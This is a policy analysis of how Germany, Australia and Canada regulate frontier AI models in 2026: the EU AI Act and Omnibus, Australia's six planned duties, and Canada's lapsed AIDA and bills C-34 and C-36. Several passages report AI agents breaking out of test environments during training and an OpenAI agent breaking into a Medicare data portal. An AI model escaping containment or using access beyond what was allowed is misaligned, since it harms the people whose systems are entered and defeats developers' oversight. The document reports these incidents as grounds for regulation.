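Germany once opposed binding rules for models. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose models. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself, so they wanted the Act to regulate uses and leave models to codes of conduct. Developers would publish "model cards" describing a model's capabilities and limits, and breaking a code would at first carry no penalties.

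Industrial policy was part of the reason. Germany had Aleph Alpha and France had Mistral, and both governments hoped these companies would catch up with American developers.

The Act included binding duties despite the three governments' opposition, but Germany still voted for it. Part of their idea remains in the Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way to meet those binding duties.

Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in May 2025 at the head of a different coalition, focused on products. At the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair on 19 April 2026, he promised to push for lighter EU rules on AI and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI" from them, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). The EU was still negotiating the Omnibus at the time. Edinger (2026) reports in *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, an article in the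 left-wing daily Junge Welt, that exhibitors at the fair were showing systems that predict when a machine will need maintenance, AI agents that organise production, and robots for the assembly line.

Germany got at least part of what it wanted. Henrich (2026), in *Auf der Suche nach einem "einfacheren" Regelwerk für KI*, a report for the broadcaster ZDF, attributes the Omnibus's delays partly to pressure from the German government. Germany may also have succeeded on machinery. Its bill originally counted machines among the products in the AI Act's main list, but the final version, which the Bundestag adapted to the Omnibus, named the EU's machinery regulation separately. This suggests manufacturers will look mainly to machinery law for their duties, which is close to what Merz had asked for.

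After the summer's break-ins, the government moved the other way on frontier models. *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026) reports that on 3 September Wildberger called for international oversight modelled on nuclear supervision and said that the risks were real. Later that month, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) quoted Karl Lauterbach, who chairs the Bundestag's research committee, saying that self-regulation by companies would not be enough. Lauterbach had been health minister in the government that backed self-regulation in 2023. Merz signed the September Call on 21 September, and eight days later Wildberger again demanded more safety from AI companies.

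At home, the German government then mostly provided funding. In answers to parliamentary questions in October, it pointed to €250 million for efforts to make AI safer, according to Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*. It declined to make suppliers of software to the state disclose which code an AI had written. Neither decision puts a new duty on frontier developers, and changes to such duties would in any case be made at EU level.

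### The case for lighter rules

Merz argued in Hannover that industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI because it would make industry more efficient, save resources and above all cut costs. A program that predicts when a bearing will wear out does not decide who gets a job or a loan, and if it is wrong, the factory loses an afternoon's production. Safety law already covered machines that could injure someone before the AI Act, and a manufacturer that has to satisfy both may do much of the same work twice.

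At the government's Digital Summit in November, Wildberger said he took the risks of AI seriously, but that the greatest risk was to move too slowly and decide nothing. Germany would then become even more dependent on others and miss chances for growth, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Merz* (2026). cash.ch's *Deutscher Digitalminister will mehr Tempo bei KI* reports that he also wanted regulation to leave more room for innovation. On this view, lighter rules also help with safety, because a country without successful AI companies has little say in how others build their models.

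The argument for relief from the AI Act is stronger for machines than for the economy as a whole. In a press statement, Oliver Falck of the Ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, named other problems in Germany: its high-tech sector is too small, its administration is not digital enough, and its schools and universities adapt too slowly. Relief from the AI Act would change none of these. Christoph Neuberger, who directs the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Deutschlandfunk that a balanced legal framework could even be an advantage for Europe. Neither he nor the ministers gave figures.

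### AlgorithmWatch's reply

Critics of the September Call object to the kind of solution the government is seeking. Matthias Spielkamp, the director of AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the wish to protect society but said that politicians had misunderstood the problem, because they were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European law and existing laws against hacking, and to hold developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

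He is right about the timing. The Commission already has its enforcement powers, whereas the institution the September Call proposes does not exist. Germany's record also supports him, since for more than a year it had no authority in place to enforce bans it had voted for.

His demand for prison sentences is harder to meet with existing law. The AI Act provides for fines, not prison. German hacking offences require intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict an executive whose agents broke out of a test meant to contain them. Negligence would be easier to prove, but a legislature would first have to make it a crime. The EU also cannot enforce its law against a developer that stays out of the European market, even though that developer's agents can still attack a German hospital. That is the best argument for an agreement with other countries, and the EU can enforce its law while it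 negotiates one.

### Do the two positions conflict?

Within five months, Merz asked for less regulation of AI and signed a call for more, but the two requests mostly concerned different things. His speech in Hannover was about AI in factories, while the September Call is about the most capable models. Germany pressed for relief in the Omnibus, which left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. A government can consistently want strict rules for the few companies that build frontier models and lighter rules for manufacturers of products such as packaging machines.

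In 2023, the earlier German government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the models. The present government has almost reversed that position and wants to control the models while sparing many of their uses. The break-ins of 2026 are a good reason for the change, because they happened during testing, before any customer had used the models.

The two positions begin to conflict when industry uses frontier models. Some of the agents that organise production may well run on an American general-purpose model. If such an agent counts as industrial AI and falls outside the AI Act, the factory's supplier has fewer duties to test it. Safety then depends more on the model's developer, who cannot test for every factory. Lighter rules for such products therefore make Germany more reliant on the AI Office, which it does not control.

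The government's wish for simpler rules also extends beyond factories. According to Henrich, the Digital Summit's programme included the question of how to make the EU's AI rules "simpler", which could mean the rules for products or those for models. Franziska Weindauer of TÜV AI.Lab, a company that develops tests and certificates for AI systems, told him that clear gaps remained in the oversight of frontier AI. Germany will be working against the statement that Merz signed if it asks the EU to shorten the Model Report or weaken the requirement for outside testing, but not if it only asks for relief for machines.

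## Australia: from voluntary guidance to a planned frontier AI law

Unlike Germany, Australia is free to write its own rules for frontier AI models, but it has not yet done so. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for companies that develop them and a new regulator to enforce those duties. The government plans to introduce national legislation in 2027, the Australian AI Standards, which will include the duties and also cover data centres. The same Labor government proposed binding rules in 2024 and dropped them in 2025, so this is its third policy in little more than two years.

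### The guardrails of 2024

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, published a proposals paper on "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. It defined high-risk AI and set out ten guardrails and three options for making them law, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Firms' duties would have covered areas such as data quality, data security and passing information about a model down the supply chain. At the same time, Husic released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which firms could adopt immediately.

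Husic's reason, given in a statement that the science news site Scimex published at the time, was that more Australians needed to use AI and that this required building trust. The consultancy KPMG welcomed the voluntary standard, according to IT Brief's *Australia launches new AI safety standard with mandatory guardrails*.

TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* describes a survey from the same period in which 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were right. On average, they followed 12 of 38 recommended practices. This was a good reason not to rely on the voluntary standard alone, since a firm that wrongly thinks it is already careful has little incentive to adopt it.

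The guardrails were mainly about uses of AI, such as recruitment software. Two months later, a Senate committee tried to extend them to models. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended passing a dedicated law for the whole economy and explicitly including general-purpose models in a list of high-risk uses. The second recommendation was awkward because a model is not a use. It also set no capability threshold, so a small start-up's model could have had the same duties as OpenAI's best model.

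### The retreat of 2025

The government abandoned the idea of a dedicated AI act in 2025 and relied instead on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The government's National AI Plan left AI to the existing regulators in each sector. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that a new AI safety institute would advise those regulators.

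The argument for this was economic. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort, because poorly designed regulation could stifle the development and adoption of AI. It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, but called this estimate very uncertain.

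Existing law can adequately regulate many products, but Australia had no regulator responsible for checking how a foreign developer trains and contains its models, and advising the existing regulators would not have changed that.

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported. In it, the government compared AI to two other general-purpose technologies, electricity and the internet. The government changed its approach again three and a half months later.

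### The standards of July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Albanese promised to legislate national standards for AI. His press release, *AI in Australia's interests*, is mostly about large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs and save water. He also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The government had published expectations for data centres in March, but the law firm Clayton Utz notes in *From Principles to Power Points* that these were guidance rather than law.

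On the same day, Albanese set up an Office of AI in his department. It coordinates the design of the standards and brings together AI work across the government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

Albanese gave sovereignty and public trust as his reasons. Information Age reported that he warned in his speech against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He defended the earlier approach, saying it had been natural at the time to deal with AI issue by issue and sector by sector. Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs a centre on AI governance at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

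The July release says almost nothing about the safety of frontier models. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the company did not tell the government until September. The government had therefore decided to legislate before it learned of the breach, but the breach explains why frontier developers became so prominent in its plans.

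### The committee's letter

Both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). On 12 October it sent Albanese a letter with early advice. The committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to them. The committee argued that the Medicare breach had shown the need for such safeguards.

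The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the AI inquiry's letter. The government later described its plans as aligned with the committee's advice, which would mean less if ministers had helped to shape that advice.

### Six duties for frontier companies

Albanese and three of his ministers announced the duties on 10 November. On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, traces each of the six duties to a recommendation in the committee's letter.

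The announcement describes each duty in about a line. To see what the duties might require in practice, suppose a Californian developer sells its current model to Australian banks and is training a better one.

First, the developer would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. Even before any bank had used the new model, the developer would have to guard it against theft and stop its agents from leaving their test environment. The reference to development matters because OpenAI's model was still in training when it broke into the Medicare portal. But the training takes place in California, so an Australian regulator would have to rely on the company's documents or on help from abroad.

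The second duty is to identify and manage serious risks. For cyber attacks on banks, the developer might take much the same steps as under the EU's Code of Practice. But the Australian announcement lists no specific risks, whereas the Code lists four that every signatory must assess. The announcement also does not specify whether a developer would have to withhold a model whose risks it could not reduce.

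Third, the developer would have to allow independent evaluation. The Australian AI Safety Institute would do the testing, according to officials cited by Information Age. The developer would have to give outsiders enough access to find what its own staff had missed, perhaps including a version without the usual safeguards. Because the developer would only have to allow evaluation, it could comply by doing nothing if the institute never asked to test the model.

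The fourth duty is to notify the government rapidly of incidents. According to the Associated Press, these would include "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The developer would need monitoring that could detect when an agent had entered someone else's system, and an employee with the authority to report it. The definition would also cover a chatbot that invents a court case, so without a severity threshold the regulator would receive thousands of trivial reports.

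Fifth, the developer would have to maintain and publish a safety and security framework, a document that the EU's Code also requires. A bank could read it before buying, and a researcher could compare it with what the company did. A company will not publish details that would help an intruder, so the regulator may need a fuller, confidential version.

The last duty is to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. If the regulator added a test for a new kind of cyber attack in 2029, the Californian developer would have to run it, even if parliament had not amended the act. This would keep the law up to date, but a company entering the market could not know what it would later have to do. The announcement does not specify whether parliament, a minister or the regulator would write the updates.

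### What the committee would add

The committee's final report, which contained 46 recommendations, appeared on 24 November, two weeks after the announcement. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) gives the fullest account.

The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. Evaluators working alongside engineers can see much more than they would by testing a finished model, such as a failed safety test that never appears in the published framework. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This is sensible because almost all frontier training happens abroad and Australia could not station its own people in every laboratory.

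It also recommends clear deadlines for reporting incidents and wider "limited-use protections". If the Californian developer had to report that an agent had escaped, the regulator could not use that report to fine it, but could still investigate and penalise it using other evidence. The protections would give companies less reason to hide incidents, though the regulator would have to prove independently what a company had already admitted.

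Other recommendations include a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, more money for the AI Safety Institute, licences for large data centres, and a way to pay Australian authors whose work companies use for training. Senator Pocock dissented on copyright. He wants AI companies to be required to ask permission first, and copyright law to stay unchanged for three years while the government enforces existing protections.

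The committee's additions do not bind the government, which announced its proposed duties before the final report came out. The government would have to put the additions into the bill for them to take effect.

### What is still undecided

The government defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technology. This definition is too vague to determine whether the law would cover a particular company. In its first article, Piper Alderman asks whether the test will depend on training compute, capability, revenue or something else.

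The phrase "operating in Australia" also needs a definition. A company that sells to Australian banks presumably operates there, and so does OpenAI, which is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. But a law tied to doing business in the country would not cover a developer with no Australian customers, even if it lost control of an agent that attacked an Australian website.

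Penalties will be "significant", but the government has given no figure. An agreement on a separate bill suggests how high they might go. On 24 November, Labor and the Greens agreed on fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue for technology platforms that breach a planned duty of care to users, according to VietnamPlus' *Australia siết chặt quản lý AI và các tập đoàn công nghệ*. The government originally proposed a maximum of A$109.2 million.

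The regulator has no name yet. It could be a separate body, like the eSafety Commissioner that Australia created in 2015 to deal with online harm, or an office within a department. The choice matters because the government also wants to attract AI companies. The AI Safety Institute, which would do the testing, is part of the industry department, and that department's minister, Tim Ayres, promises to secure AI investment for Australia. A critical test result could therefore be unwelcome in the department that produced it. The EU has a similar problem because its AI Office is part of the Commission.

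There is no start date either. cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* reported that the bill would probably reach parliament in early 2027, and Information Age expected further details by the end of 2026. The government does not appear to have published a draft bill or consultation paper on the six duties by early December. *Getting it right* (2026), the September consultation paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C), concerns AI training and large data centres.

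### The government's case

Albanese mainly argues that AI companies need public consent, or "social licence", and will not get it without rules. He cited the American midterm elections in November as evidence of what happens when companies lack it. Observers saw those elections partly as a vote on data centres and AI regulation. The framework is meant to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government's reasoning has changed less than its policy, since Husic made almost the same argument for the guardrails in 2024.

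Public distrust is real. But much of the local opposition is about copyright and the electricity that data centres use, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The six duties don't address either issue, though other parts of the planned standards do. *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, a release from the trade agency Austrade, promises investors clarity and faster approvals, which may well matter more to them than public opinion.

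The second argument is sovereignty. Australia depends on foreign models, and the government hopes that companies which train models in Australia will give it more "access and influence". Legal duties could secure some information and testing, but they cannot guarantee supply. The select committee heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect Australia's access to models, even when the supplier is in an allied country. Cori Stewart, who runs ARM Hub, a centre that helps firms use AI and robotics, told Information Age that without its own AI Australia could find everything "turned off at the flick of a switch". Addressing her concern would require public investment in computing and research, which a safety regulator would not provide.

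The Medicare breach is the government's best argument for the planned law. Albanese conceded that the direct consequences were minor, but the breach showed that a training run overseas can reach an Australian government system without the government learning of it for months. Controls during development and a duty to notify address this risk. Defence Minister Richard Marles also concluded that outsiders should assess the models. This is reasonable, although an assessment before release would not have prevented a breach that happened during training.

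### Objections

Industry has so far objected less than one might expect. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the select committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. After the final report, several technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start, provided that action followed. They work for firms such as Qlik and Xero, which would probably not count as frontier developers and so can more easily welcome duties that would fall on other companies.

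Businesses worry mainly about uncertainty. In July Belinda Dennett of the industry association Data Centres Australia said that the detail would determine whether the new laws attracted investment or deterred it. For frontier developers, the most difficult detail is independent evaluation, because testers may see trade secrets. But the law firm Lander & Rogers describes AI regulation as back on the agenda in a more targeted form than in 2024. For example, a bank that only uses a model would not be subject to the six duties.

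The Productivity Commission's objection also still stands, since it wanted technology-specific rules only as a last resort. The government can reply that it tried existing law first. Even after the breach, it was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set clear skill requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked in the society's magazine, Information Age. The society would benefit from such requirements, but its concern is reasonable because even the EU's AI Office may be understaffed, and Australia would be hiring from the same small pool of experts as the companies it wants to supervise.

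More money for the institute, as the committee recommends, would help. Sharing the work with institutes abroad would help more, because several countries could use one good evaluation of a model. Even with both, Australia would still need investigators for cases where an AI agent breaks into an Australian system.

### Is Australia a "first mover"?

Albanese said on 10 November that Australia was "the first mover in this space". By then the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for over a year, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for three months. Most of the six Australian duties have an equivalent in the EU rules.

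| Australia's planned duty | What the EU already has |
|---|---|
| Security controls | AI Act requires protection of the model and the computers that hold it |
| Management of serious risks | AI Act requires it; the Code sets out the steps |
| Independent evaluation | AI Act requires the developer to test; the Code normally adds outside testers |
| Incident notification | AI Act requires reports of serious incidents to the AI Office |
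| Published frameworks | Code requires a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Response to updated standards | Code requires evaluations to match the state of the art |

The government made the narrower claim in July that its framework for data centres and AI training would be the first that any government had legislated. That may prove true, but the claim concerns infrastructure and does not extend to the safety of models.

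Australia could still go further than the EU by making outside testing and the written framework statutory duties. If the Australian bill follows the announcement, every frontier developer in the market would face penalties for breaching them. In the EU, both are part of a voluntary Code, so a company that refused to sign it, such as Meta, may propose other ways to comply.

Legislating after the EU also has advantages for Australia. Many of the companies it wants to regulate already prepare frameworks and risk analyses for the EU's AI Office, and could send much the same documents to the Australian regulator if the definitions matched. The committee recommends aligning with international standards where appropriate. If Australia wrote its own definition of a serious risk or an incident, companies would have to do the work twice, and a small regulator would have to interpret the definition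 alone.

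## Canada: voluntary commitments, and laws aimed at privacy and online harm

Canada proposed binding rules for AI in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before Australia's guardrails. Parliament never passed the Canadian rules. The government has since introduced narrower bills on online harm and privacy, and it relies on companies' voluntary commitments for frontier models.

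### The act that lapsed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced the privacy law for private companies and set up a data protection tribunal, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

AIDA originally focused on uses of AI. A company responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results, check that its measures worked, and publish a plain description of the system. It would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Breaking these rules could have cost a company C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The worst offences carried higher fines and, for individuals, prison.

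ChatGPT made this design look dated within months. In autumn 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, sent amendments to the House of Commons committee studying the bill. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact use, including recruitment, health care and policing, and added separate duties for "general-purpose systems", which people can use for many purposes, including some the developer never considered. Before releasing such a system, the developer would have had to assess the risks of foreseeable uses, reduce them and test whether the measures worked. It would also have had to help the public recognise the system's output as AI-generated.

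This resembled the EU's approach but had no separate class for the most capable models, a weakness shared by the Australian Senate committee's proposal a year later. The duties were also tied to making a system available, so they probably would not have covered an agent that escaped during training.

The committee never voted on these amendments. On 6 January 2025 the prime minister ended the parliamentary session (prorogation), which caused Bill C-27 to lapse, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. DLA Piper notes that this left Canada without a broad federal law on AI.

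Civil society groups had complained that the government drafted AIDA without consulting the public, and that the minister who would enforce it also promoted the AI industry. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said in June 2025 that the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation so that its economy could benefit from AI. The government later revived the privacy part of Bill C-27 but not AIDA.

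### The voluntary code of 2023

Champagne had launched a voluntary code for companies in September 2023 to cover the years before AIDA could take effect. Its full title is the Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems. Generative systems produce text, images, sound or video.

The code has six headings: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. It separates developers from managers, the companies that put a system into operation, and asks more of both if the public can use the system. The developer of a public chatbot promises to:

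- set up a risk management framework in proportion to the risks
- check its training data for quality and bias
- have adversarial testers look for weaknesses
- get outside audits before release
- publish what the system can and cannot do
- work on a free method of detecting its output, such as a watermark

The manager monitors the system for harmful uses after release.

Outside audits before release are close to the independent evaluation that the September Call requested three years later. But no public authority checks whether signatories have had these audits, and the code sets no penalty for skipping them.

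The first signatories included Cohere, BlackBerry, OpenText and Telus. IBM and the consultancy CGI followed in December 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not among the companies announced that year. Most of the signatories use or manage other companies' models or build specialised ones, so most of the promises came from firms that posed little frontier risk. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support the code, saying that Canada needed more builders, not more referees.

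Cohere is the main exception because it develops large general-purpose models. It has since also signed the EU's Code of Practice. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request technical documentation on a general-purpose model that Cohere offers in Europe. No Canadian authority has an equivalent right, although Cohere is based in Toronto.

### What "AI for All" promises

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. Its main aim is wider use of AI, and the announcement sets a target of raising adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034.

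*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, includes safety because Canadians' trust in AI is low. It cites a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and it reports that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. The strategy treats this distrust as an obstacle to adoption because people will not use technology they consider dangerous.

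Its first pillar contains most of the safety measures. The government promises new laws on privacy and online safety, a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, and work on labelling AI-generated content. It will spend C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. It also promises to "proactively work with frontier AI companies" and international partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats.

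Only that last promise is aimed specifically at frontier developers, and it puts no duty on them, so a company can decline to work with the government. None of the strategy's safety actions would require a developer to test a model, admit outside evaluators, publish a safety framework or report an escaped agent. The strategy says that monitoring and reporting AI incidents would help Canadians know which systems are safe, but it includes no action on incident reporting.

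The budget reflects the same priorities. The strategy provides C$700 million for computing power for smaller companies and C$500 million for a fund that may buy shares in promising Canadian AI firms. The Safety Institute gets the same amount as a programme that helps artists use AI. These sums are hard to compare, because evaluating models may cost far less than building data centres. The share purchases could later create a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of a Canadian model developer would profit from lenient rules for it.

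The strategy came out before the public learned of the July break-ins, which partly explains why it does not mention containment. The government later signed the September Call but has not announced a frontier AI bill to go with it.

### Tumbler Ridge

A mass shooting had by then changed the Canadian debate about chatbots. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the account did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, so OpenAI contacted them only after the attack.

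Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, and the company said it would change its criteria for contacting the police. Many Canadian politicians saw the case as evidence that companies should not decide alone when a threat to the public is serious enough to report. When the government introduced its online safety bill in June, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said self-regulation by platforms was not keeping people safe (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*). *Canada Moves To Regulate Online Safety*, a legal commentary on the bill from Mondaq, cites Tumbler Ridge as an example of risks that people underestimate.

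The criticism of OpenAI's policy is fair, because the company had set the threshold itself and no public body had approved it. But the known facts do not establish that ChatGPT caused the attack or that a report eight months earlier would have prevented it. A lower threshold would also give the police the private conversations of many people who would never hurt anyone.

The case has little to do with how capable the model was, since a company with a much weaker model would have faced the same decision about the same messages. To change how companies make that decision, legislators need rules for the chatbot service, which the government's bill provides.

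### Chatbots in the Safe Social Media Act

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Public debate has mostly been about its plan to keep children under 16 off social media, but the bill also covers some chatbots. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a critic of the bill, reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the House of Commons debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November.

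The *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), as published on the Parliament of Canada's website, defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet and that the public in Canada can reach through a website or an app. The service must also converse using adaptive, human-like answers that are not fully scripted in advance, and be able to simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship or therapy, over several sessions. The government can exempt systems that serve only certain purposes.

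ChatGPT appears to meet all five conditions. A model that a developer offers only to other businesses probably does not, because the public cannot use it directly. If one of those businesses builds a companionship app on the model, the duties fall on the app's operator. An unreleased model is also outside the definition, however dangerous it is.

Operators of regulated chatbots would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content. Harmful content covers seven categories, including content that encourages a child to self-harm and content that incites violence. Operators would also have to prepare for crises and reduce the risk of harmful chatbot behaviour. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) mentions a ban on chatbots posing as humans. Each operator would publish a digital safety plan explaining how it complies.

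The crisis rules come closest to addressing the problem in Tumbler Ridge. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) explains that companies would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting users who intend to harm themselves or someone else. This openness would not in itself lower the thresholds, so OpenAI could have published its 2025 policy and still not reported the account to the police. Regulations under the bill could specify crisis measures further, but nobody can yet tell how strict they will be.

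The same is true of much of the bill. Each of the three main chatbot duties has a separate section that leaves measures to regulations. Geist reports that one member of parliament defended this by claiming that a bill that settled everything would need 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible. Some flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it means parliament votes on duties without knowing what they will require in practice.

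One category of harmful content, terrorist content, overlaps with the dangers of frontier models. It includes offering someone training, skills or expertise so that they can commit an act of terrorism. If a public chatbot taught an extremist to make a chemical weapon, its operator could have broken the duty to reduce that risk. But the bill defines terrorism by its political, religious or ideological purpose, so this category would not cover content that helped a gang extort money from hospitals.

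### The privacy bill and the shared regulator

Bill C-36 followed on 15 June. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, the third attempt in six years to modernise the privacy law for companies. Parliament of Canada's page for the bill, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed it awaiting second-reading debate in July, well behind Bill C-34.

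Its rules for AI mostly concern decisions about individuals. Companies that use automated decision systems would have disclosure and transparency duties, according to the law firm Blakes. The term covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, from a simple set of rules to a neural network. A lender would therefore have the same duties whether it used a frontier model or a simple scoring formula. Blakes calls these rules less comprehensive than the framework in Bill C-27.

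The two bills would share a regulator. Bill C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, whose members the cabinet would appoint. Bill C-36 would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and give it responsibility for privacy, as the law firm Fasken (2026) explains. One of its members, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints, and either the company or the complainant could ask the full Commission to review the decision.

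Solomon told a conference in Montréal in September that this would be "a regulator with teeth", able to impose billions of dollars in fines. The technology news site BetaKit says the maximum penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and that Canada's present privacy regulator lacks such powers. For offences under Bill C-34, courts could impose fines of up to C$20 million or 5%. In each case the greater amount applies. Bill C-34 counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large company could not reduce its fine by running the chatbot through a subsidiary.

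A company would need more than C$33 billion in global revenue to owe a C$1 billion penalty at the 3% rate. Google and Meta earn far more than that, so Solomon's figure is possible for them, but most chatbot companies could never owe that much.

The Commission does not exist yet. Geist quotes the Conservative member of parliament Jacob Mantle as saying that, by the government's estimates, the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could pass regulations or give guidance. If parliament passed Bill C-34 in spring 2027, the chatbot rules might not be fully in operation until well into 2028.

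### Duties on services rather than models

Bill C-34 regulates whoever operates a service, and Bill C-36 regulates organisations that handle personal information, but neither imposes duties for AI models themselves. A developer can fall under both bills, and OpenAI probably would. It would then have duties for ChatGPT and for its users' data, but no duty to find out whether the underlying model can break into a power station's computer systems.

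| Event | Bill C-34 (online harm) | Bill C-36 (privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot encourages a child to self-harm | Operator must reduce this risk | No specific rule |
| A lender uses software to decide on a loan | No rule | Lender has transparency duties |
| A developer trains a model on Canadians' personal data | No rule | General privacy rules |
| A developer releases a model without testing its hacking ability | No rule | No rule |
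| An agent escapes from a test and attacks a Canadian company | No duty to contain it | Possibly, if the developer obtains personal data |

Privacy law comes closest to regulating the model itself, because it can cover the data a developer collects for training. It would protect the people in that data but not the victims of a later attack, since a developer could obtain every record lawfully and still produce a model with dangerous abilities.

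### Why the government prefers targeted laws

The government says that existing laws mostly respond after harm occurs, and it wants companies to prevent it. Bill C-34 applies this preventive approach to harms that Canadians already experience, such as bullying and sexual deepfakes. The dangers of AI models are harder to measure than these harms, for which a law can name the victims, the content and the company responsible. A bill about models can also stall easily, as AIDA did.

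Targeted rules also leave room for useful products. Karadeglija and Lee report that Culture Minister Marc Miller said the government had decided against barring children from chatbots because, although chatbots can do serious damage, they also have a role in education. The government can set safeguards for a homework helper without telling its developer how to train the model.

The government is pursuing international cooperation on the models themselves. It signed the September Call and, in November, the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. Its strategy promises shared evaluation standards through the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026, and describes joint work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Cooperation makes sense for a country that imports most of its frontier models, because a developer is more likely to take a request seriously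 from a large group of customers.

The third part of the policy is public funding for research. The government has committed C$150 million to Yoshua Bengio's work, three times the strategy's funding for the AI Safety Institute. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montréal that is developing AI to oversee the agents that frontier companies deploy. LawZero's independence from the market is valuable because a company selling agents has less reason to build a tool that stops them. If the research succeeds, Canada could contribute to safety in a way that a small regulator could not.

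None of these policies requires a developer to cooperate. A shared evaluation standard is useful only if someone can get access to the model, and a safe design from LawZero protects people only if companies adopt it. Germany can rely on the AI Office's legal power over developers, and Australia plans to create a regulator. For now, Canada brings money and expertise to these partnerships but has no comparable power.

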